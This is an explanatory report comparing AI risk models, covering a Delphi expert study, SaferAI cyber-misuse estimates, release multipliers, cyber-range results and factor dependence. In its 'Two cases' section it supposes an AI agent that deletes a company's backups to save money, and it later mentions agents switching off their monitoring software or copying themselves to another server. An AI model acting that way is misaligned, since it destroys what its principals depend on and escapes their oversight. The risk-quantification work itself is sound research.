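In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, a reprint of their 2018 paper), Liu, Lauta and Maas apply the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure to the survival of humanity. The hazard is what kills us, the vulnerability is how we die, and exposure is the interface between the two. They object that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards, when a minor shock could bring down a society that is fragile enough. With AI, they worry about a superintelligent machine, but also that unemployment,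 routine automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could damage relations between countries so badly that governments fail to cooperate against climate change or engineered diseases.

The paper's main addition is a classification of vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human. Others exist because nobody built a defence, as with asteroids, or because somebody built something badly, as with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer chips. Still others exist because somebody wants them, as when an intelligence service keeps quiet about a software flaw in order to exploit it. Funding might provide an asteroid defence, but getting the intelligence service to disclose the flaw would take a law or a change of policy. The paper, written by legal scholars, argues for giving governance a larger place beside technical fixes.

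Their scheme has a serious flaw as a basis for multiplication, though, because it lists AI as a hazard, as a vulnerability ("misaligned" AI) and as an exposure. This repetition is harmless in a checklist, where the aim is to overlook nothing, but multiplying the terms would count AI three times.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to put numbers on these ideas. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. The study recruited 272 experts for three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated 24 risks and, for each one, judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were.

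The study defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems, and sensitivity is how much the actor would be harmed if the hazard occurred. The experts gave one combined rating, so a 5 for finance could mean that banks use AI widely, that they would suffer badly from a failure, or both. These problems need different remedies, because a bank can reduce its dependence on AI without becoming any better at surviving a failure.

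This definition also leaves out some victims. A small clinic that uses no AI has almost no exposure in the study's sense, yet a criminal can use AI to attack it. In disaster research, the clinic would count as exposed because the attack can reach it.

The study supplements a list of hazards with expert judgments about who is vulnerable and who could prevent the harm. The experts rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most. They assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These findings make liability, insurance and enforcement relevant, because they would make the people able to reduce a risk bear more of its cost.

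The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If current practices continued, their estimates averaged 21.0 percent for cyberattacks and weapons and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures express belief and are not measured frequencies. The two figures also can't be added, because the categories overlap. The cyberattack category covers people using AI as a weapon, while the capabilities category covers harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or accident. An AI system that helped make a bioweapon would belong in both.

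Saeri and colleagues observe that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 2.1 percent a year, or a return period of 48 years. Australian rules set a return period of 500 years or more for most buildings, even though the failure of one building is a far smaller disaster than a million deaths.

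Some published breakdowns of risk come from outside disaster research. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI systems, splits risk into contributions from data, hardware and the model itself, and adds them. Eliminating the hardware problems therefore leaves the other two contributions in place, whereas in a product it would reduce the total to zero. The sum helps find which part of a system needs repair, but in its basic form it has no separate term for the people the system might harm.

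### Two meanings of exposure, and missing units

The word "exposure" has different meanings in wind engineering and disaster research, which can confuse anyone combining the wind-loading chain with the latter. The American wind code sorts sites into Exposures B, C and D, according to WBDG, an online guide to building design. B is the roughest ground, such as a suburb or a wood, and D is the smoothest. This terrain affects the strength of the hazard, while exposure in disaster research is a count of what the hazard can reach.

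An AI example needs both kinds of exposure. Suppose a developer restricts a public model to vetted users. Fewer criminals can get its help, so terrain exposure falls, but the number of hospitals with weak computer security stays the same. If 500 of those hospitals then improve their security, their vulnerability falls and neither kind of exposure changes. An analyst with one box labelled "exposure" might enter only the release condition or only the hospitals, which would leave a whole factor out of the estimate.

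The chain covers one building, so an estimate of AI harm across a country needs an extra link for the number and value of the targets. It also needs a rule to keep that link separate from the dynamic link. If an attack on a software supplier spreads to 2,000 shops, the analyst can count the shops as exposed from the start or treat them as amplification of the first loss, but doing both would be double counting.

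Such mistakes are easier to catch in wind engineering because the quantities have units. The chain goes from wind speed in metres per second to pressure in pascals to movement in centimetres. Even the roughness of the ground is expressed as a length, which engineers can estimate from Google Earth images with promising results, according to Stathopoulos and Alrawashdeh. The strengths of cyberattacks and safeguards have no comparable units, so an analyst could count the same safeguard under both terrain and aerodynamic effects without any visible error in the arithmetic.

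A partial remedy is to sort attackers into classes, from novices to state agencies, and fill in every row separately for each class, as the engineer does for bands of wind speed. Classes are cruder than a physical scale, but with them each row's result can be the input to the next.

Ratings from 1 to 5 do not solve the problem, because a 4 is not twice a 2, so multiplying the ratings is meaningless. Even a scale with figures attached can leave gaps or group outcomes of very different severity. In the Delphi study, a "severe" financial loss stops at $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The top level also puts permanent authoritarian rule alongside a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues concede that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

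### Two cases

A criminal might ask a public AI model to help write ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a second case, a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent deletes the company's backups to save on storage.

| Link | Public model misused for ransomware | Agent that exceeds its instructions |
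|---|---|---|
| Wind climate | Attempts per year, from incident reports and the developer's abuse records | Tasks per year, times an unknown rate of serious overreach |
| Terrain | Refusals, monitoring and account closures | Permissions, monitoring and human approval |
| Aerodynamic effects | Security updates and offline backups | What the agent can already reach, and whether anyone can undo its actions |
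| Dynamic effects | Losses to the victim's customers and suppliers | Effects on other automated systems, and the same fault in other copies |
| Criteria | A limit on yearly losses | The same limit, if the harm has a price |

The ransomware column is fillable, at least roughly. Take some invented figures. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to get help from the model, and 10 percent get past the safeguards. Of the attacks that follow, 5 percent succeed. Each successful attack reaches a company with $20 million at stake and destroys 10 percent of it, and losses to customers and suppliers raise the total by half:

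1,000 per year × 0.10 × 0.05 × $20 million × 0.10 × 1.5 = $15 million per year

The $20 million is the value in the extra row for exposure. AI accounts for only part of the result. If the same 100 criminals would have attacked anyway and succeeded 3 percent of the time, the losses without AI would have been $9 million, and the uplift is $6 million. The model would exceed a limit of $10 million a year on total harm but not on uplift, so whoever sets the limit has to specify which one it covers.

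Real figures would be uncertain, but evidence for them exists in principle. Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates for cybercrime can be based partly on precedents, whereas misalignment has no historical base rate.

That gap affects the first row of the agent's column. A company can count the tasks it gives an agent, but the rate of serious overreach is much harder to estimate. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without one case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or up to 3,000 incidents a year for a company that runs a million tasks a year. Each new model also needs a new record, because it may behave quite differently from the last one, whereas Davenport could assume that past winds represented future ones. And there is no obvious scale for ranking overreach by strength, from deleting a temporary file to switching off the software that monitors the agent.

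An analyst needs separate terrain factors for "internal only" in the ransomware and agent cases. Keeping a model inside the company that built it is the most sheltered condition for ransomware, because criminals cannot use the model. For an agent, it may be one of the least sheltered, because the developer's staff might give the agent access to valuable code and computers that no outside customer would let it touch.

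Terrain and aerodynamic effects also overlap in the case of the agent, which starts inside the target's network with a valid password. Taking away its permission to delete backups is both a safeguard on the agent and a defence of the target, so the analyst has to choose one row for it. A ransomware gang has to break in from outside, so the model's safeguards and the victim's defences are separate obstacles.

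The dynamic row is difficult for a different reason. It divides the total loss by the loss at the first target, and an AI failure may have no first target. Investigators can trace a ransomware attack from the first victim to its customers and suppliers. But if 1,000 companies use the same faulty agent, all of them could lose their backups in the same week without any connection between them.

The criteria transfer most easily, because a company that loses $2 million has lost the same amount whatever the cause. They work less well for overreach that does no immediate damage. If an agent copies itself to another server without permission, the computing time may cost only a few dollars. The concern is what the copy might do later, which a limit on yearly losses would not account for.

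## What do published AI risk models multiply, and what do they find?

AI companies routinely publish test scores, such as the share of hacking exercises a model can solve. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such a score is only an input to a risk estimate. It is not in units of harm, and it leaves out who would attack, whom and how often. Several groups have tried to supply these missing factors, in most detail for cybercrime, which leaves at least some record of attacks and losses.

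### From a test score to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For attacks by people, it multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The method has six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into these factors, and estimates a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. The analyst then picks test scores that indicate how much a model could help, asks experts how each factor would change for a model with a given score, and combines their answers in a simulation. Events could contradict the resulting estimate. If it is a tenfold rise in losses and yearly losses do not change, something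 in the estimate was wrong. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets.

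To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the researchers divided it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. A tactic counted as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. The experts estimated the probability of success at each step, given success at the previous one, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Some steps were set to 100 percent to avoid counting the same failure twice. For example, an attacker who fails at reconnaissance may never launch the attack, and the number of attempts already reflects that.

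The baseline figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from years when AI gave attackers little help. The study took its test scores from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The experts looked at the hardest task a model could solve and judged what an attacker could do with such a model. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is most of what a phishing attack requires.

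The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty. Each expert therefore had to give 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated everything again. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by answering as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

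The simulation fits a probability curve to each estimate. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Repeating these last steps many times produces a range of yearly losses. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert preserves any tendency that expert has to estimate high or low across all factors.

### What the nine cyber models found

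With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated yearly loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate rose most for phishing by amateurs, although the benchmarks provide the least evidence about that scenario. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The language model reasoned that current tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also trace part of the fall to the shape of its estimates. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a curve whose mean is

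mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $20 million but could be as low as $10 million or as high as $200 million, which gives a mean of $48 million. If the language model's estimate has the same most likely value but a narrower range, from $15 million to $40 million, the mean is $22.5 million. The expected loss falls by more than half even though the most likely damage is unchanged. The two negative results are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone.

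The study also identified which factor contributed most to each increase. Logarithms are the natural way to divide an increase among factors that are multiplied together. If AI doubles the number of attackers, raises the success rate by half and raises the damage by a fifth, the expected loss grows 3.6 times. The logarithms of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 are 54, 32 and 14 percent of the logarithm of 3.6, and these percentages are the three factors' shares of the increase. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first. A defence aimed only at the volume of attacks, or only at their quality, would therefore miss much of the estimated increase.

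In the ransomware models, the number of groups attacking small businesses rose while the number attacking large companies hardly changed, so the models did not show attackers moving up to larger victims. The results for critical infrastructure were mixed. More attackers targeted large facilities, but successful attacks on them rose less than successful attacks on small ones.

Human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario for small businesses. The language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70 percent lower. Such gaps compound when factors are multiplied. An estimator who is 50 percent too low on each of three quantities gets a product one eighth of the right size. In some cases, the experts' estimates of the total increase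 in risk were more than ten times the language model's. If the experts were closer to the truth, the risk estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

The human estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulation takes an equal share of its draws from each of the nine experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and present them as a starting point for finding out where experts disagree.

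Their model also has no equivalent of terrain, as if every building stood on open water with nothing to slow the wind. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they have modified a downloadable model.

### A formula with a multiplier for release

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add the missing factor, and their formula is the closest published counterpart to the short product in a wind code. For each pathway,

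expected harm = s × N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. The multiplier s depends on how the model is released. It is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's service, lower when access is more restricted and higher when the weights can be downloaded. Anterola and colleagues call s an "exposure scalar", but it corresponds to terrain exposure in the wind-loading chain, not to a count of targets.

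The researchers wanted a common measure because AI companies define dangerous capabilities differently. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no such threshold. Expressing the thresholds in dollars per year would let an outsider compare them.

The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of harm worldwide each year. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten pathways. For each pathway, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause, as a share of the existing number, and how often the extra attempts would succeed. The table gives their inputs for a scenario in which the public can use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

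| Pathway | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.20 billion |
| Common malicious software | 20 million | 15% | 0.12 | $20,000 | $7.20 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 0.20 | $250,000 | $15.00 billion |
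| Ransomware, smaller businesses | 500,000 | 10% | 0.30 | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large organisations | 50,000 | 10% | 0.60 | $4 million | $12.00 billion |
| Data theft, large organisations | 25,000 | 10% | 0.60 | $4 million | $6.00 billion |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended systems | 2,500 | 5% | 0.01 | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 5% | 0.01 | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
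| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.002 | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 2% | 0.001 | $10 billion | under $0.01 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.90 billion |

In the phishing row, AI adds 20 percent to the existing 80 million attempts, which is 16 million more. Of these added attempts, 12 percent, or 1.92 million, succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. The first four rows, all common crimes, account for 73 percent of the headline figure. The four most sophisticated kinds of attack account for less than half of one percent, because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mainly draws less skilled people into attempting them and that nearly all of these people fail.

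Apart from the $500 billion total and the two success rates of 0.60, the inputs are the authors' assumptions, offered to illustrate the method. They chose the baseline values so that the ten rows would add up to the total. They acknowledge that the dominance of common crime is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

The table also leaves out a large part of what the general formula covers. It counts only the extra attempts and assumes that AI doesn't help criminals who were already attacking. In the baseline, 10 percent of phishing attempts succeed. If AI raised that to 12 percent for existing criminals as well as new ones, the 80 million existing attempts would cause another $16 billion of harm. Making the same adjustment to the first six rows adds $96.5 billion, which brings the total to about $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI-assisted defence, which would lower the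 total.

### How much a restricted release would have to achieve

Anterola and colleagues set a separate release multiplier for each of five levels of attacker skill. Three of the levels are enough to show the pattern.

| Release condition | Least skilled attackers | Groups attacking large organisations | Attackers with the skill of a state | Total extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
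| Public access | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Vetting excludes nearly all amateurs, but a state can set up a front company that passes the checks. Vetting therefore changes the mix of attackers as well as their number, which a single multiplier for all attackers would not capture. Groups attacking large organisations account for 27 percent of the extra harm under public access and about half when only vetted users have access.

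Each multiplier starts as the product of the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's capability they can use, how fast they can use it and the chance that nobody detects them. A term for leaks, such as theft of the model, is then added, so even perfect vetting would not bring the multiplier down to zero.

To find out how restrictive access would need to be, Anterola and colleagues divide a limit on yearly harm by the harm under public access:

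$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

Safeguards would have to cut the harm to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, or to 0.74 percent for a limit of $500 million. Under the assumed multipliers, vetted access would cut it to 0.47 percent, below both thresholds. But nobody has measured those multipliers, which would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users defeat the model's refusals and how often thieves take over legitimate accounts. The 1.5 percent figure is best read as a target for an audit. It is inversely proportional to the $500 billion baseline, which is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

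The $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models. As Anterola and colleagues describe it, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Their $67.9 billion is a yearly total over more than two million incidents, most of them costing about $10,000 each. They say that they use the $1 billion only as a rough benchmark and that exceeding it does not mean a model has crossed the legal threshold.

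The same table gives a very different result under the law's threshold of $1 billion in harm per incident. Only the last two pathways have an average harm above that threshold. With the paper's inputs, AI adds 0.0024 successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure and 0.00024 at national scale, which together amount to one attack in about 380 years. This estimate is fragile because AI also adds 0.35 successful attacks a year through suppliers, at an average of $500 million each. If one in ten of those exceeded $1 billion, an incident over the threshold would occur about once every 27 years. A model can therefore be far over a yearly limit and still rarely cause an incident of the size the law describes. Whoever sets the limit has to decide which of the two measures matters.

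According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, not for exceeding a shared limit on harm. The law therefore doesn't enforce either version as a cap.

### The cyber-range results

The 0.60 success rate for attacks on large organisations is the only input that comes from testing an AI model. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model has to complete a 32-step attack. Anterola and colleagues preferred it to Cybench because leading models already solved about 93 percent of Cybench, leaving little room to tell them apart. The table shows the results they collected and the headline figure that each completion rate produces if the other inputs stay the same.

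| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions | Extra harm under public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

These results are from spring 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished three times as often. When every step in a chain is necessary, the completion rate is the relevant number, and the average number of steps completed is a poor predictor of it.

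Most of the headline figure does not depend on this test. A model that never completes the range still gets $49.9 billion, because the formula assumes the same extra phishing and fraud whatever the result, so the total is a poor way to compare models. The result is also uncertain because the test had only ten attempts. The exact 95 percent interval for 6 completions in 10 attempts is about 0.26 to 0.88, which corresponds to a headline figure between $58 billion and $76 billion. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts.

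A range result should be stated with its token budget, just as a wind speed is stated with its reference conditions. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the results in the table are for a budget of 100 million. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that scores zero with a small budget may therefore finish the attack with a larger one.

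It is also doubtful that a completion rate on a range can stand in for the success rate of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues estimated the same quantity a second way, by multiplying step probabilities taken mostly from the SaferAI ransomware study:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The factors cover the steps from getting into the network to making money from the attack. Their product is 0.084, about a seventh of the 0.60 from the range, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy. Using 0.084 instead of 0.60 would reduce the contribution of attacks on large organisations from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the headline figure to about $52 billion.

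Their practical proposal does not depend on the dollar figures. They suggest requiring a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero, at a fixed token budget and over a preset number of trials. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met that condition. OpenAI introduced safeguards and a programme for vetted users under its own framework, while Mythos Preview's higher score triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. The rule is cruder than an estimate of expected harm, but an outside tester can check whether a model meets it without knowing how many criminals there are.

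### Why the authors give no figure for biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues apply the same product to biological weapons, with harm measured in casualties, but decline to assign values to its factors. Cybercrime records contain some counterpart to each factor, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate the probability of each step, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

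Biology also has no equivalent of the cyber range. Written tests of biological knowledge cover only part of the pathway, and leading models have reached the top score on some of them. Trials that compare people working with and without an AI model come closer, but they are small, differ between developers and are hard for outsiders to repeat.

A high score on the knowledge tests may therefore be weak evidence about the whole pathway. Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains in the steps that depend on information barely change the overall chance of success while the practical steps remain very difficult. This is right about the absolute chance, but not about the ratio. Suppose AI raises the probability of one step from 0.4 to 0.8, and the remaining steps together have a probability of 0.001. The chance of success is still tiny, but it doubles from 0.0004 to 0.0008, and so does the expected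 harm. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people an attack could kill. They add that automation is already eroding the practical obstacles, and that some steps can be completed in more than one way, so multiplying the probabilities along a single route would understate the chance of success.

These papers instead describe the missing evidence, mainly expert estimates of uplift, with stated intervals, for each of the hardest steps. A wind engineer with no weather records could likewise write down the chain but would have no data for its first step.

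### Bands and hidden states

If point estimates would be falsely precise, an analyst can use ranges. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Engineers in those industries trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning about a factor of ten. They would rather cover many kinds of risk roughly than a few precisely.

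There is still a product underneath. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

The assessor then looks up the combination of likelihood and severity in a table with ten levels of risk. Using bands instead of single numbers makes it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but the bands widen quickly when multiplied. If the likelihood is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and the harm is between $10 million and $100 million, the expected harm is between $10,000 and $1 million a year. A third factor with a tenfold band would widen that hundredfold range to a thousandfold one. A range that wide can be used to separate trivial risks from enormous ones, but not to tell whether a safeguard has halved the risk.

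Wisakanto and colleagues cover what happens after the first damage in more detail than the cyber models do. They list "propagation operators", the ways in which harm grows or changes as it spreads. For example, small errors in automated medical decisions can build up over time, and if many hospitals use similar models, the same patients may receive the wrong diagnosis at all of them. These operators correspond to the dynamic link of the wind-loading chain, but an assessor usually has to judge their effect from comparable events, whereas an engineer can calculate a gust factor.

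*CENTRY* departs further from multiplication by adding the contributions of data, hardware and model. It is a design for monitoring one AI system in use, and it treats the three contributions as hidden states, which affect what the system does but cannot be observed directly. The monitor predicts the system's next interaction with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two differ greatly, it revises its estimate of the hidden states and can then restrict the data, computing power or models that the system uses. The estimate therefore changes as the system runs, whereas a wind-code formula gives one answer at the design stage.

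The paper proves many guarantees for the design, each under stated assumptions. One of them shows what the approach still needs from outside. The monitor sees only its own risk rating, so the true risk can exceed its limit in two ways: the rating is also over the limit, or the rating is wrongly within it. Hence

P(true risk over limit) ≤ P(rating over limit) + P(true risk over limit while rating is within it)

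If the two probabilities on the right are 2 percent and 1 percent, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 3 percent. The monitor is meant to keep the first probability low. A company can estimate the second only from cases where someone knows the true harm and can compare it with the rating. It could collect such cases for billing errors or wrong diagnoses, but it would have none for a catastrophe that has never happened.

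## What happens when the factors depend on one another?

Suppose a burglar has to pick a lock, get past an alarm and open a safe. The probability of doing all three is exactly the product of the probabilities of each step, provided that each one assumes success at the earlier steps. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however closely the steps are related, even though a burglar who can pick locks is probably good with safes too.

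Analysts often multiply something else, namely an average for each factor that they have estimated separately. For two quantities X and Y, the true average of the product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E stands for the average. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, Cov(X, Y), which is positive if X and Y tend to be high at the same time, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

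Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so its average is 0.3. If two such factors always have the same value, their product is 0.01 half the time and 0.25 the other half, which averages 0.13. The product of their averages is 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the covariance. With more such factors, the ratio of the average product to the product of the averages grows quickly.

| Number of factors | Product of the averages | True average if the factors move together | Ratio |
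|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.00073 | 0.0078 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.0000059 | 0.00049 | 83 |

Dividing a plan into finer steps can therefore make this error larger, even though it looks like more careful work.

Multiplying the averages can also give too high an estimate. If one factor is always 0.5 when the other is 0.1, their product is always 0.05. The product of the averages is still 0.09, which is 80 percent too high.

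The chain rule and the covariance formula give the same answer if the analyst applies both correctly. Suppose half of a group of attackers are novices, who succeed at any step with probability 0.1, and half are professionals, who succeed with probability 0.5. At the first step, 30 percent succeed. Five sixths of those who succeed are professionals, so the success rate at the second step is 43 percent. By the third step, 96 percent of the remaining attackers are professionals, and the success rate is 48 percent. Multiplying the unrounded rates gives 0.063, as in the table.

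Anyone estimating the third step therefore has to consider only the attackers who would have completed the first two. A person who thinks of attackers in general will answer 0.3 for every step, and the product falls to 0.027.

### AI capabilities tend to rise together

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for evading detection.

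The same problem arises when the analyst is unsure whether a future AI model will be weak or strong at most steps of an attack. Entering a middling figure for every step underestimates the average risk across the two cases. The simulation by Murray and colleagues captures some of this dependence by taking all the values in a run from one expert. If a single expert thinks both cases are possible, the simulation captures less of that expert's uncertainty unless it also links the draws within each run.

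Estimating the dependence directly takes a lot of work. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, so five parameters have 10 and ten parameters have 45. Few experts could give 45 sensible correlations on top of the ten parameter estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra quantities may be too uncertain to be worth adding, and see this as a practical reason to use fewer parameters.

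Ignoring dependence is especially dangerous when multiplying the failure rates of safeguards. Suppose a developer uses two filters, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous requests. If the misses are unrelated, 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both. If the filters are versions of the same language model, they may miss the same requests, and as many as 10 percent could get through. Testing each filter separately doesn't show how much their misses overlap, so the tester has to run both on the same requests and count how many get past both.

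Release conditions can produce the opposite error if developers restrict their most capable models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. In an invented example, a stronger model would cause $100 million of harm a year if the public had access to it, and a weaker one would cause $10 million. The developer releases the weaker model to everyone but gives only vetted users access to the stronger one, which cuts the stronger model's harm to $1 million a year.

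| | Harm under public access | Release multiplier | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | $100 million | 0.01 | $1 million |
| Weaker model | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| Average | $55 million | 0.505 | $5.5 million |

Multiplying the two averages gives $27.8 million, about five times the true average of $5.5 million. Anterola and colleagues' release multiplier avoids this error if the analyst applies it to one model at a time instead of using industry-wide averages for capability and access.

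### What conditioning on skill repairs

Anterola and colleagues treat dependence differently in their two misuse models. In the cyber model, they note that multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, but acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages and do not condition on the attacker's skill. In the biological model, they do condition on skill. They reason that a team that gets through one difficult laboratory stage is more likely to get through the next, because both require the same practical skill.

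Conditioning on skill means multiplying the step probabilities within each class of attacker, then averaging across the classes. In the earlier example, novices complete all three steps with probability 0.001 and professionals with probability 0.125. Averaging the two gives the correct probability, 0.063. The roof calculation with its fragility curve likewise multiplies within each band of wind speed before adding.

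This removes only the dependence that comes from differences between the classes. If half the professionals succeed at each step with probability 0.3 and half with probability 0.7, their average chance of completing three steps is 0.185, not the 0.125 obtained by cubing the average probability of 0.5. Smaller classes would reduce the error, but each class needs its own estimates.

Conditioning on skill also cannot correct an error that affects every class. If the analyst has overestimated the AI model's abilities, the step probabilities may be too high for novices and professionals alike. The other factors in the formula can also depend on one another. Skilled groups may succeed more often and cause more damage per success, so multiplying the average success rate by the average loss would underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues avoid much of this problem by calculating the ten cyber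 pathways separately.

Dependence might also explain part of the gap between the two success rates for attacks on large organisations, 0.084 from seven step probabilities and 0.60 from the cyber range. The experts behind most of the seven figures were asked for conditional probabilities, and if they gave them, 0.084 is the correct product. If they gave ordinary success rates instead, the chance of completing all seven steps could be as high as 0.50, the probability of the hardest step.

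That upper limit applies when every attempt that passes the hardest step also passes the rest, so the probability of completing the whole chain equals the probability of passing the hardest step. Even this extreme case does not reach 0.60, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation. The simulated attack also has a different goal, taking over a network, whereas most of the step probabilities come from a study of ransomware.

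### Bayesian networks

The main alternative to simply multiplying the factors is a Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised. It is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take. Software then combines the tables to calculate the probability of any outcome.

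A small network can represent the earlier example. One node stands for whether an AI model is strong or weak, which are equally likely, and arrows run from it to three attack steps. Each step succeeds with probability 0.5 if the model is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Because the steps now share a cause, the network gives a probability of 0.063 that the whole attack succeeds.

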